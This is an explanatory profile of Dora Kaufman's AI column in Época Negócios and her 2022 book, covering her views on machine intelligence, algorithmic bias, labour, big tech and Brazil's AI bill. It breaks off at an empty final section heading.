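# Dora Kaufman's Época Negócios column on AI, business and society

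## What is the column, and what record of it can be read?

Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP), writes a column on artificial intelligence (AI) for *Época Negócios*, a Brazilian business magazine. The column covers how AI works, its effects on jobs, privacy and health, and the power of the companies that build it. In 2022 Autêntica published her book *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* (Demystifying Artificial Intelligence), a collection of articles from the column.

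This account draws on that book's table of contents, reviews of it, and Kaufman's papers, interviews and public testimony, but not on the text of any column. A chapter title shows what an article was about and sometimes what it concluded, but not its reasoning. The book stops at April 2022, so anything here about her later views comes from other sources, each named in the text.

### Kaufman's background

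Kaufman came to AI from business and the study of communication. HIIG's *Dora Kaufman*, an older, undated profile from a Berlin internet research institute, lists a first degree in economics, an MBA, a master's degree in communication and semiotics (the study of signs), and more than 30 years of work in the market. During those years she held senior positions in investment banks and was a partner and manager in marketing agencies. In 2009 and 2010 she was a visiting researcher in the computer science department of New York University's Courant Institute, where she lectured on marketing and social networks.

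In 2012 and 2013 she led a study of networks linking companies and consumers in Brazil. According to HIIG, seven companies supported it, including Google, the bank Itaú, the retailer Magazine Luiza and the credit-data firm Serasa Experian. Google's support is relevant because she later wrote a column about the company's ethics guidelines for AI, but it isn't evidence of what she concluded about them.

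Kaufman has a doctorate in digital media from the School of Communications and Arts of the University of São Paulo, with a research stay at the Sorbonne. *Dora Kaufman*, a profile by the Brazilian international relations think tank CEBRI, lists two postdoctoral fellowships. She held one at COPPE, the graduate engineering institute of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, and the other at PUC-SP, in the programme where she now teaches. The programme, Intelligence Technologies and Digital Design (TIDD), is part of the university's school of exact sciences and technology, but its students also work on social questions. In a book that grew out of a TIDD master's project (Instituto Palavra Aberta, 2023), the author credits Kaufman's supervision for any accuracy in the research.

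Her research concerns the ethical and social effects of AI. *O papel dos algoritmos de inteligência artificial nas redes sociais* (Kaufman and Santaella, 2020), written with the semiotician Lucia Santaella, is about recommendation and ranking systems on social media, and starts from the worry over fake news that spread through the United States and Europe from 2016. *Inteligência Artificial e os desafios éticos* (Kaufman, 2021) is about the difficulty of turning general principles such as justice and dignity into working rules. In a footnote to the 2021 paper, she describes Davi Geiger, a computer scientist at the Courant Institute, as her mentor on AI technologies. Geiger also wrote the afterword to the 2022 book, and the AI researcher Fabio Gagliardi Cozman wrote its preface.

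Kaufman also has a public role outside the university. In November 2024 Fundação Itaú, the Itaú bank's foundation, took 40 people from 18 institutions on a 15-day tour of Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hong Kong, Beijing and Seoul to study AI in education and culture. *Futuros possíveis* (2025), a special issue of the magazine SSIR Brasil that came out of the trip, lists her among the specialists who supported the group and includes an essay by her.

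### The magazine and its readers

*Época Negócios* is a magazine launched in March 2007. Its publisher, Editora Globo, belongs to Grupo Globo, Brazil's largest media group. The magazine covers business, economics, technology and innovation under the motto "Inspiração para Inovar" (inspiration to innovate). Its natural readers are managers, entrepreneurs and professionals who want to know what a new technology means for their work, and they don't need to know any computer science.

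Kaufman also contributes to two newspapers from the same group, the general daily *O Globo* and the financial daily *Valor Econômico*. Those articles are separate from the column. She returns to the same subjects in all of these places, so a view she expressed in a newspaper or at a conference may not have appeared in the magazine.

### The 2022 book and its dates

Kaufman's book *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* collects articles that *Época Negócios* published between June 2019 and April 2022, according to a bookseller's page (Natu Brazil, *Book, Demystifying artificial intelligence*). No publisher's page or review found so far confirms those dates. A price list from Autêntica (2026) gives the same ISBN as the bookseller, so both refer to the same edition, but it doesn't confirm the dates. Suaiden (2022) reviewed the book in August 2022, in *KAUFMAN, Dora. Desmistificando a inteligência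 artificial*, so it was out by then. Magalhães (2025), in *AI, human skills and the "feared" ethics*, describes the book's purpose as spreading information about AI and countering exaggerated fears, but the abstract doesn't date the columns.

None of the titles looks inconsistent with the bookseller's dates, though they don't confirm the first or last month. One column discusses Lina Khan as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the United States competition authority, a post she took in June 2021. Another gives first impressions of the European Union AI law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Five titles mention Covid-19 or the coronavirus, so those columns date from 2020 or later.

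The earliest article in the book dates from June 2019, but the column may have begun before then, since Kaufman may have left out earlier articles. The column continued after the book. The biographical note in an interview book, Rodrigues, Malheiro and colleagues (2025), *Inteligência artificial*, still describes her as a columnist for the magazine, as does the 2025 speaker's page of a creative-industries conference in Rio de Janeiro, Rio2C's *Dora Kaufman*. These notes share much of their wording with CEBRI and with a profile from a Washington research institute, Wilson Center's *Dora Kaufman*, so all four probably come from one text that she or her office supplies. They are fair evidence that she still had the column, but they don't reliably show how often she wrote it.

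The book has 70 texts from the earlier period, the 35 months from June 2019 to April 2022, which is roughly two a month if each text was one column. The actual rate could be higher, since the book may be a selection. The texts are short, at about four printed pages each, and a glossary at the back helps readers new to the vocabulary.

### What the book covers

Kaufman arranges the 70 texts in twelve parts. The table lists the parts in the book's order, with one title from each translated into English. In the table, "algorithmic bias" means systematic error that disadvantages some groups of people, and "big tech" means the few companies that own the main digital platforms and much of the computing infrastructure.

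| Part of the book | Texts | One of the titles |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals and logic of AI | 7 | Are machines intelligent? |
| AI and the labour market | 6 | Growing inequality in the labour market |
| Justice and ethics in AI | 8 | Can artificial intelligence algorithms be ethical? |
| AI and the problem of bias | 5 | Ethics by design in the development of technologies |
| The data economy and the power of big tech | 8 | Benefits and threats of intelligent automation in retail |
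| Regulatory initiatives | 6 | European proposal for AI regulation: preliminary impressions |
| AI and health | 4 | Internet of bodies: the human body as a technological platform |
| AI in the fight against Covid-19 | 6 | The limitations of artificial intelligence in confronting Covid-19 |
| AI and the climate | 3 | The future is digital green |
| AI and culture | 2 | Can you make art with artificial intelligence? |
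| Human-machine interaction | 9 | Are we addicted to technology or only in transition to the future? |
| Thinking about the future | 6 | Greatest contemporary military threat: lethal autonomous drones |

No single part dominates the book, and the largest, on human-machine interaction, makes up only about an eighth of it. For a business magazine, surprisingly few titles are about running a company. One covers retail automation and another the effect of fake news on businesses. Far more deal with how AI affects citizens, workers, patients and users. Others refer to literature, including James Joyce, George Orwell's *1984* and E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops". Kaufman evidently meant the column to explain AI and its social consequences to people in business more than to give management advice.

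The counts are less reliable than they look, because the parts don't divide the columns cleanly by subject. The clearest example is surveillance, which has no part of its own but, judging by titles, has six columns, as many as work or regulation. Three titles on facial recognition or the privacy of the face are in the part on justice and ethics. The part on bias has another, along with a column on London's street cameras, and the sixth, on digital surveillance against the coronavirus, is under Covid-19. Health and Covid-19 together have ten texts, which would make them the largest group in the book, but some of the Covid-19 texts have little to do with medicine. One of these is titled "Artificial intelligence is not intelligent, it is pure statistics". A column with a similar title, "Artificial intelligence is neither intelligent nor artificial", is in the part on climate. A reader looking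 for her views on machine intelligence would miss both by reading only the part on fundamentals.

The number of texts on a subject is also a poor measure of conviction. A columnist writes about what is in the news, and six pieces on Covid-19 in these years may reflect the pandemic more than her lasting interests. Not all the titles state a view, either. More than a dozen of the 70 end in a question mark, including four of the six on work. Others are flat statements, such as the one declaring that self-regulation, in which companies set and police their own rules, has failed.

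Change over time is the hardest thing to learn from the contents list, which is arranged by theme and has no dates. The order of the columns is unknown, except for the few that can be dated by a public event. Kaufman may have turned towards regulation in 2021, when governments did. The titles on Khan and on the European proposal would fit that, but two columns out of 70 are weak evidence.

### Machine learning, predictive AI and generative AI

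Most of the column's subjects depend on machine learning, which means building software by fitting a statistical model to data instead of writing every rule by hand. Early AI researchers tried to write rules for tasks that people do by intuition, such as recognising a face or a spoken word, and mostly failed because nobody could state the rules fully. Kaufman explains that this failure led researchers to build systems that extract patterns from data.

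A company's email filter is an everyday example. If a programmer tried to list every phrase that marks a message as junk, the senders would soon change their phrases. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of messages that people have already labelled as junk or legitimate. The model gives a numerical weight to features of each message, such as certain words or the sender's address, and combines them into a score. During training, an automatic procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the score with the correct label and adjusting them to reduce the error. The finished filter applies the same weights to new messages.

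Kaufman treats deep learning as the technique behind most current AI applications. It is a form of machine learning that stacks many layers of calculations, each building a more abstract description from the simpler one below it. In an image, for example, the early layers may register edges and the later ones whole objects. From 2012 deep learning outperformed the alternatives, particularly in recognising images and speech. Kaufman lists four limitations: it needs a lot of data, it needs powerful hardware, people cannot readily explain how it reached a result, and the results can be biased. Much of her writing on ethics draws on the last two.

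Predictive AI classifies, scores or forecasts from past data. A supermarket uses it to estimate how much bread to bake on Saturday, based on earlier sales, the weather and the calendar. The output is a number or a category that somebody then acts on. Streaming services similarly estimate which film a subscriber will watch next. Kaufman uses that case to show that the stakes vary, since a bad film recommendation does far less harm than a bad recommendation in health care, surveillance or education.

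Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code. An online shop, for example, can enter a product's size, material and colour and get back a paragraph for the sales page. Both kinds of AI are based on machine learning, but they differ in what they produce. The difference is large enough that Santaella (2025), in *A inteligência artificial sob a égide da ética*, warns against treating AI as a single thing, especially since generative systems arrived.

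OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI to a mass public, in November 2022, seven months after the last article in the book. The collected columns therefore date from a period when AI in a Brazilian company usually meant prediction. Generative AI does appear in Kaufman's writing from that period. One column is about making art with AI, another touches on therapeutic chatbots, and her 2021 paper mentions deepfakes, which are synthetic images and voices that imitate real people.

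## What did she argue about machine intelligence, ethics and work?

Kaufman's views on ethics and jobs depend partly on what she thinks AI is. If a system finds patterns without understanding them, it can't answer for a decision, and people remain better suited to work that takes judgement. Kaufman states several of these positions outright in the titles of her collected columns. She argues for them most fully in an essay for SSIR Brasil and an interview with Rodrigues and colleagues, both from 2025.

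### Is AI "pure statistics"?

The title "Artificial intelligence is not intelligent, it is pure statistics" is a claim about how machine learning works. A junk-mail filter, for example, scores words without understanding the message. In her SSIR Brasil essay, Kaufman makes the same point about AI in general, writing that algorithms find statistical patterns but don't understand the real world, so they can't tell a useful pattern from a meaningless coincidence. Magalhães, reviewing the 2022 book, summarises its position similarly: AI has no intelligence of its own, only an advanced statistical ability to identify patterns and optimise processes. The abstracts of Magalhães's review and Suaiden's two-page review contain no objections to any of the book's arguments.

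Kaufman blames some of the confusion on the name. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that founded the field, had first used the phrase "automata studies". According to Kaufman, it attracted little attention, so he chose "artificial intelligence", which invited comparison with people. She adds that companies now exploit the ambiguity to keep users engaged. One of the collected columns is about describing machines in human terms, and another is about how people both overrate and demonise AI.

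In the essay, Kaufman argues that overrating AI is the present danger, because people who mistakenly believe it has surpassed human intelligence will hand over critical decisions without thinking. She also opposes demonising AI, and answers the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who treat advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. She calls this speculation about future systems and says there is no scientific evidence that AI will reach that level. She also objects that Ord relies on a 2016 survey of AI researchers with a response rate of only 21 per cent. The objection is fair, but a weak survey isn't evidence that such systems will never arrive.

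Her main argument for a gap between AI and human reasoning comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation and won the 2011 Turing Award. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a certain medicine recovered faster than those who didn't. The medicine may have worked, or doctors may have given it mostly to younger patients, who would have recovered quickly anyway. To tell which explanation is right, one has to know what would have happened to the same patients without the medicine, and the records alone don't show that. Pearl concludes that a machine needs a model of cause and effect, and Kaufman concludes that neural networks don't reason as people do because they learn correlations.

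In the interview with Rodrigues and colleagues, she said a "decisive test" of the potential of large language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude was whether they could solve mathematical problems. She added that these models can't emulate human reasoning, and that the idea of machines soon matching human cognition could not be further from reality.

Later results on that test have contradicted her argument. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics.

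These results are hard to reconcile with Kaufman's statement in the essay that neural networks can't answer questions that break the rules of their training. A new proof still follows the rules of mathematics, but no training text contained the answers.

The results don't settle what kind of thing the systems are, since a model may reach a proof by a process quite unlike a mathematician's, with no awareness of what the proof means. Most of Kaufman's sources support this claim about the nature of AI, not a claim about what it can do. She cites a 1985 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman compared machine thinking with flight, noting that an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings as a bird does. *Viés no aprendizado de máquina em sistemas de inteligência artificial* (Cozman and Kaufman, 2022) opens with the same lecture, so she was already drawing on it a few months after the book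 came out. Feynman's comparison is a good reason to think that machines work differently from people, but not that they will achieve less, since aeroplanes fly faster than birds.

Another of her examples, AlphaGo, is a similar case. The program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that no human player had made. Kaufman also says that reasoning requires search, or exploring possible options, and that neural networks lack it. But AlphaGo combined neural networks with a procedure that searched ahead through possible moves, so a system built around a neural network need not share the network's limits.

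Pearl's argument does concern capability, because he names questions that a machine without a causal model can't answer. The mathematical proofs don't refute him, because proving a theorem doesn't involve working out from patient records whether a medicine caused a recovery. Mathematics was therefore a poor test of the causal reasoning that Kaufman, following Pearl, thought machines lacked.

Her own definition of AI also fits awkwardly with the title. After comparing 13 definitions in the essay, she proposes defining AI by its task rather than its technique, so that a system counts as AI when it replaces actions that require a human decision. A purely statistical system could meet that definition and do many of the things people use intelligence for. "Pure statistics" is a defensible description of how the models learn, but it is misleading when used to predict what they will be unable to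 do.

### Who is responsible for an AI system?

Another title in Kaufman's book holds that ethics belongs to human action and that there is no ethics of AI. A bank's software may refuse a loan, but it has no intentions and can't be held responsible. The people who chose the data, bought the system and let it decide are responsible.

Kaufman says in the essay that people's values and companies' commercial interests shape AI systems, and she quotes the historian Melvin Kranzberg's rule that technology is neither good nor bad, nor neutral. In the interview, she says the job of the field of AI ethics is to identify and reduce risks, with human supervision at every stage from development to use.

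Her position rules out the excuse that "the algorithm decided", but it doesn't identify which person is responsible. Dozens of people at several companies may contribute to one system, and perhaps none of them foresaw a particular result. Kaufman's distinction between two kinds of transparency helps a little. The people building a system make each choice and can explain it, but the workings of a deep neural network are much harder to explain. A company can document why it picked certain data even when it can't account for a particular output. Investigators would then know who chose what, though they would still have to divide the blame if several reasonable choices together led to a bad result.

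She told Rodrigues and colleagues that bias can enter at many of these points. Developers decide which variables to include and how many layers the network has. Photographs on the internet come disproportionately from people in developed countries with good equipment, so light-skinned faces dominate. The people who label the data have to fit a complicated world into a few fixed categories.

### Facial recognition and unequal errors

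Kaufman's most frequent example in the columns on ethics and bias is facial recognition. She separates three tasks: detecting whether an image contains a face, classifying the person by sex, age or ethnicity, and identifying who it is. In the interview she cites Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of commercial systems that classify faces by gender. She says a Microsoft system misclassified 6.3 per cent of faces overall, but 20.8 per cent of dark-skinned women and no light-skinned men. She attributes the gap to training data with too few women and people of colour.

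In an example with invented numbers, a company is building software to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The software scores each pair for similarity and reports a match if the score is above a cut-off. The company has 1,000 training pairs, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. Its cameras capture group B's faces with less contrast, so genuine matches in that group get lower scores. The training procedure tries three cut-offs and keeps the one with the fewest total errors.

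| Cut-off | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Errors with 900 A and 100 B | Errors with 500 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 30% | 45 + 30 = 75 | 25 + 150 = 175 |
| 45 | 8% | 9% | 72 + 9 = 81 | 40 + 45 = 85 |
| 40 | 14% | 5% | 126 + 5 = 131 | 70 + 25 = 95 |

With the original data, the procedure chooses a cut-off of 50. The company can truthfully report an overall error rate of 7.5 per cent, although the rate for group B is 30 per cent. Nobody instructed the software to treat group B worse, but the training set contained so few of its members that errors on them had little effect on the total. With 500 pairs from each group, the procedure chooses 45 and the error rates are almost equal. Group A does slightly worse than before, and somebody at the company has to decide whether to accept that.

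Skewed data can therefore produce a gap like the one in the audit, but the figures Kaufman cites measure errors, not their cause. Poor images or careless labelling could also have contributed.

A larger sample doesn't always help. Kaufman's example is a CV-screening system that Amazon introduced in 2014. A year later, she says, the company found that it favoured men, and in 2017 Amazon dropped it. The company had trained the system on ten years of CVs from a mostly male industry, and the system learned to repeat that imbalance. More CVs from the same years would have been imbalanced in the same way.

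Facial recognition also raises problems besides accuracy. Several of Kaufman's titles are about privacy, the right to anonymity and surveillance cameras. Better data could fix the bias by helping a system recognise everyone equally well, but that would also make surveillance more effective. Anonymity depends on limits to where and when anyone may use the system.

Two columns extend the concern about bias beyond faces. One is about the "gender data gap" and women who are invisible in a world designed by men. Its title echoes Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women* (2019). A familiar example of such a gap is the car crash test that uses a dummy with a man's proportions. Even precise measurements from this test teach engineers little about how the car protects women.

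In the other column's title, Kaufman says that voice interfaces could include more people but have discriminated in practice. She doesn't say who loses out. Someone who has trouble reading or typing has much to gain from speaking to a device. But if the training recordings include few speakers with that person's accent, the device is likely to get their words wrong more often, just as the invented software made more mistakes on group B.

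Kaufman mentions audits and technical methods for reducing bias, many from the technology platforms themselves, but says there is no consistent benchmark yet for comparing how well they work. She also recommends using AI as a partner to human experts, not as an independent decision-maker. That safeguard is weakened by another error she describes, the belief that a system must be objective because it is a machine, since a reviewer who believes this will approve the system's mistakes.

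Magalhães also highlights Kaufman's view that people from the humanities, as well as the exact sciences, must take part in understanding AI critically. In the invented example, an engineer could calculate the error rates, but choosing between the cut-offs also requires a judgement about fairness.

### Inequality, the "unemployable" and coexistence

Kaufman's columns on work cover journalism and access to justice, but three of her titles concern the labour market as a whole. One is about growing inequality, another is about how to avoid a class of "unemployable" people, and in the third, the sustainability of work depends on "positive coexistence" between humans and AI.

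An "unemployable" person has only skills that machines can supply more cheaply, whereas an unemployed person may still have skills that an employer wants. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had helped to popularise the fear of an unemployable class in *Homo Deus*. Kaufman asks how to avoid such a class, so she treats it as a danger that people can still prevent.

In the interview with Rodrigues and colleagues, Kaufman uses a lecture that the economist Daron Acemoğlu gave at UNESCO in October 2024, shortly before he won the Nobel Prize, to explain the danger that AI can increase inequality. This can happen if AI replaces workers without creating as many new jobs, or if the new jobs need different qualifications. A bookkeeper who loses a job to software gains little from a vacancy for a data engineer. But AI can also complement people's work. An insurer could use the same software to dismiss half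 its claims staff or to give all of them more time for difficult cases. Acemoğlu argues that institutions, policy and the distribution of power determine which happens. Kaufman agrees that the outcome is open and says it is important to refute predictions of a dystopian future.

Some of her advice is for individuals. In one column she asks whether the reader is prepared to work in the 21st century, and in the interview she says all professionals, especially knowledge workers, must learn about AI to stay competitive. Training can help a person get one of the available jobs, but it doesn't determine how many jobs employers create or how they share the gains. If Acemoğlu is right about what causes inequality, a well-prepared workforce could still face it.

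Kaufman's case for partnership also assumes that machines find patterns and people do the reasoning. The mathematical results weaken that assumption, since proving a theorem is reasoning by any ordinary standard. They weaken Acemoğlu's argument less, because it depends on what employers and governments do with AI and not on a fixed limit to its abilities. Even so, using AI to complement workers becomes harder as fewer tasks remain that only people can do.

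## What did she argue about data, big tech and regulation?

Governments can't steer AI towards helping workers, or towards any other goal, without some power over the companies that build it. Kaufman writes about how strong those companies have become in her columns on the data economy, and about who should limit them in her columns on regulation. The columns' titles give her conclusion, but her reasons come mostly from a 2023 Senate hearing, a 2024 conference panel and the 2025 interview with Rodrigues and colleagues.

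### Free services and the "platform state"

In one of the titles in her 2022 book, Kaufman describes free technology in exchange for personal data as "the best and the worst of capitalism in a simple swap". In a typical case, a navigation app gives drivers free directions, and the company records where they go and when. It can use these records to improve its traffic forecasts and sell advertising. Better forecasts attract more drivers, who supply more data. A new rival has no users and therefore no traffic data, so it starts with a worse product even if its engineers are just as good.

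In another title she asks whether user-generated data are common or proprietary goods. Each answer has a drawback. If traffic records, for example, belong to the company, rivals and city planners can't use them. If they belong to individual drivers, each has little bargaining power, because one person's record is worth almost nothing alone. Common ownership would help planners but could expose people's movements.

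Free services also pose a problem for competition law. US authorities had long judged a company's power largely by its effect on consumer prices, a test that free apps easily pass. Lina Khan became known for a 2017 article arguing that this test missed the power of platforms such as Amazon. In the title of her column on Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission, Kaufman calls her a "vigorous threat" to the power of the technology giants, apparently with approval.

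The column on the "platform state" is about the power of big tech. Its title doesn't define the term, but Kaufman describes something similar in the interview. She says companies are gradually taking over work that used to belong to governments, although nobody elected their leaders to govern the digital world. She cites *The Tech Coup* (2024), in which Marietje Schaake criticises democratic governments for outsourcing so many key functions. For example, a ministry that keeps its records on a company's servers depends on a supplier that the government may also need to fine.

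### Why public authorities should regulate

In the title of the last column in the book's part on regulation, Kaufman concluded that self-regulation has failed and that regulating AI falls to public authorities. She said in the interview that companies aim to deliver value to their shareholders, which often conflicts with what is best for society, and that they use intellectual property law to keep their algorithms secret. Both points would support her conclusion, because a company that polices itself has a motive to be lenient and also controls the evidence.

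She was also wary of state power. In one title she says that China has ethics for the use of data and AI, but its government has unrestricted power to decide. Two other titles refer to George Orwell, and one of them contrasts convenience with an "Orwellian nightmare". A government can write strict rules for companies and exempt itself, so regulation also needs to limit the regulator.

In a column about technology that decodes the human brain, Kaufman discusses the information gap between the people who make technology and the people who legislate on it. Another column deals with the "idiosyncrasies" of Brazilian public authorities in relation to AI.

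She also wrote a column of first impressions of the European Union's proposed AI law, which sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and imposing strict duties on others. Her view of the proposal isn't clear from the column's title. In October 2023, she told Brazilian senators that the European Parliament's changes that June had made the proposal much more complex, and she questioned whether that version was workable.

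### The Senate hearing of October 2023

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, a proposed general law on AI based on a draft by a commission of legal experts, reached the Senate on 3 May 2023. On 31 October, Kaufman spoke by video to the Senate's temporary committee on AI at a hearing on elections, disinformation and journalism. She spoke eighth of nine, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). Because earlier speakers had covered the day's topics, she used her ten minutes mainly to discuss how Brazil should go about making the law.

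She said she was "absolutely" in favour of a legal framework for AI, but that this bill wasn't ready to become one. She considered it the best of the AI bills in Congress and the others ineffective at both protecting society and encouraging innovation. But senators had had only six months to consider it, while Brazil had debated its internet law for five years. The bill also left out generative AI. Another speaker, the law professor Tainá Aguiar Junquilho, explained that generative AI had arrived a week before the legal experts delivered their report.

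Kaufman was most concerned about enforcement. A law on AI needs technical standards, indicators and inspectors, and she asked who would inspect a technology with little or no transparency. She argued that the existing regulators for each sector should lead, perhaps with a central body to coordinate them. The health regulator Anvisa would then examine a diagnostic tool, since its staff already know how to recognize a dangerous medical error.

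Junquilho objected to leaving out a central authority. Without one, she said, control would be fragmented and it would be unclear who should inspect or audit. Her objection is strongest for software used across sectors, such as a program that screens job applicants, because no sector's regulator would obviously be in charge. Their positions were close, since Junquilho accepted a role for sectoral regulators and Kaufman accepted a coordinating body, but they disagreed about which should lead.

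Kaufman feared that Congress might pass a law so complex that it would be hard to apply, or so general that it would protect nobody. A complex law would favour market concentration, because large companies can always find ways to comply. To avoid both outcomes, she proposed a council of sectoral regulators and university research institutes, with a rotating secretariat. The council would start from the bill, study the problems in each field and propose a framework. It might later become the coordinating body. She wanted the Senate to treat the debate as urgent without rushing the vote.

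Several speakers supported parts of this. Celina Bottino, of the Institute for Technology and Society, welcomed the council as a way to bring in more evidence. Renata Mielli, who coordinated Brazil's internet steering committee, agreed that the Senate should be cautious. João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policy, also wanted strong sectoral rules and saw no great urgency, although he thought the bill's format suited the size of the problem.

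Kaufman discussed elections only in her closing remarks. She said they weren't the focus of her research, but that she knew of no case in which AI had significantly affected a result. Other speakers had mentioned Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target political advertising. Kaufman recommended *Network Propaganda* (2018), by Yochai Benkler and colleagues, which she said had found practically no interference by the firm in the 2016 US election. She added that the conditions for misusing AI already existed and that Brazil's electoral court should prepare.

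By 2025 she sounded more worried about the future, though her view of the harm done so far had hardly changed. In the interview, she called disinformation produced at scale by generative AI a significant threat to democracy, because citizens who can't tell true from false may stop trusting any source. She also cited the economist Sergei Guriev, who judged in December 2024 that AI disinformation had not yet done substantial damage to democracies.

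### The 2024 panel

Kaufman returned to the bill in 2024 at a technology conference in Brasília. *Uma regulação eficiente da IA terá que ser feita por muitas mãos*, a news item from Serpro, the federal government's IT company, covers her panel with a representative of the data protection authority and a lawyer who works with start-ups. The moderator, Serpro's Douglas Siviotti, gave the best-known conclusion, that the choice between regulation and innovation is a false one. He said all the participants agreed that good rules make a safer environment for innovators, as Brazil's data protection law had done.

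Kaufman was more guarded in her quoted remarks. "We need rules," she said, because society was adopting the technology very quickly. She repeated that excessive compliance demands can favour market concentration. She thought it was too early to judge how heavy the bill's duties would be in practice, since that would depend on detailed rules from sectoral agencies.

Serpro reports that she argued there was an "urgent" need for regulation, whereas a year earlier she had called only the debate urgent. She may have changed her mind as the bill improved, but "urgent" is the reporter's word and doesn't appear in the quotation. Her warning about concentration and her reliance on sectoral agencies had not changed.

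The version of the bill that the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 ties duties to the risk of each use. Brasil de Fato (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which could count as low risk for unlocking a phone and high risk for mass surveillance in public. The bill also creates a national system for AI regulation and governance under a supervising authority. This is more centralized than Kaufman had asked for, but Siviotti noted in a summary of the panel that the text left room for sectoral bodies to make decisions.

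### Big tech as the state's "adversaries"

In the 2025 interview, Kaufman said regulation was clearly needed, but that writing and enforcing the rules would cost the state a great deal. She called the American big tech companies the state's main "adversaries" in the process. They run the digital infrastructure and supply essential services to society and the state, so they know early where the technology is going and can steer it to suit their interests.

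She also described how staff move between government and industry. She said that 75 per cent of the lobbyists large technology companies hired in 2019 came from government or political jobs. Even President Biden, who appointed Khan and other critics of the industry, had technology executives on influential government committees. Hiring former officials gives a company people who know how its regulator works, though it doesn't prove that the company has captured the regulator.

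Kaufman cited the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Tommaso Valletti, who want the state to shape the AI market instead of reacting to companies' excesses. A government could do this through its purchases, for example by refusing to buy AI systems whose makers won't allow an independent audit. That would give it some influence before any general law was in force, if it had other suppliers to choose from.

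### AI literacy

Another part of her answer is AI literacy, which means knowing enough about how AI works and what harm it can do to use and judge it. Kaufman recommended public campaigns that cover both the workings of the technology and its risks. She gave these examples in the interview:

| Place | Measure, as she described it in 2025 | Who learns |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Media literacy as an essential civic skill in the school curriculum | Pupils |
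| Estonia | Media literacy in national-language lessons, with separate programmes for the public sector | Pupils and public employees |
| Beijing | At least eight hours of AI education a year from September 2025 | Pupils |
| California | A 2024 law adding AI and media literacy to school curricula | Pupils |
| European Union | Article 4 of the AI Act, a duty on providers and users of AI systems to ensure sufficient AI knowledge among their teams | Staff |
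| Brazil | Article 17 of Bill 2338/2023, a duty to train people who operate and use AI systems, with special attention to vulnerable groups | Staff and others involved |

The Finnish and Estonian programmes concern media, not AI, and she used them as models to extend. The European and Brazilian measures mainly concern training at work. They might help a bank employee notice when a credit system is making mistakes, but they would do little for the customer whose loan it refused. School lessons reach more people but take years to have an effect. Literacy also cannot replace regulation, because even a well-informed customer cannot inspect an algorithm that the bank keeps secret.

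The legal examples are less settled than the table suggests. Article 4 took effect in February 2025, but that November the European Commission proposed dropping the duty on companies and instead requiring itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. Companies may no longer face the duty in the form Kaufman described. The Brazilian article is still part of a bill that deputies can change.

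### Does regulation hold back innovation?

The main objection to the bill came from business. Before the Senate vote, Brasil de Fato reported resistance from the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta. In May 2026 the business newspaper Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) argued that the bill, if deputies left it unchanged, could create uncertainty instead of the predictability its supporters promised. A start-up that can't tell whether its product counts as high risk may delay or cancel the launch.

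But having no law also creates uncertainty. In a study of the bill, the industry federation of Minas Gerais state (FIEMG, 2025) made that point about Brazil's lack of specific AI rules and called for clear regulation that promotes innovation. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) reviewed the Chamber of Deputies' hearings on the bill and concluded that they had reinforced the view that regulation and innovation are complementary.

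Kaufman accepts part of the objection, agreeing that badly designed rules can do harm, especially to smaller companies. Suppose that audits and paperwork cost any company with a high-risk system R$1 million a year. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of R$10 million, but only 0.01 per cent for one with sales of R$10 billion. In the interview, she proposes flexible regulation, with close cooperation between regulators, universities, civil society and industry associations. Flexibility also has a drawback, because a company can't plan around rules that an agency has yet to write.

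Google and Meta resisted Brazil's AI bill, though they might have been expected to welcome it if heavy rules reliably helped the largest companies. One possible reason is that some of its costs would fall mainly on them. Caldero (2026) explains in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that the bill would require AI developers to pay the holders of rights in the works they use. These payments would grow with the amount of material a developer takes, so they needn't favour big companies as a fixed cost does.

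Kaufman has, in effect, got the extra time she asked for. The Chamber held 12 hearings between May and September 2025. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote and said progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The deputy responsible for the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still working on his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By July the Chamber had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). In early November Caldero still described the bill as before the Chamber.

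In the interview, Kaufman herself explained the risk of waiting, using a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980. People can't easily foresee a technology's effects until it is widely used, but by then it is hard to control. Her 2023 advice addressed the problem of foreseeing effects, since a council studying each sector would have learned more before Congress acted. But a long delay makes control harder, because companies and public bodies have kept adopting AI in the more than three years since the bill reached the Senate, and each system they come to depend on will be harder to change.

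Deputies have moved faster on the market power that Kaufman wrote about in her columns. On 3 December 2026 they passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. It would create a unit in Cade, the competition authority, to examine companies of "systemic relevance" and prepare decisions on special obligations for them, such as making their systems work with those of other companies. Because these obligations would apply only to companies that Cade designates, they would spare small firms much of the burden that Kaufman worries AI rules would impose. The bill now goes to the Senate.

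## What did she tell companies, and how did generative AI change the subject?

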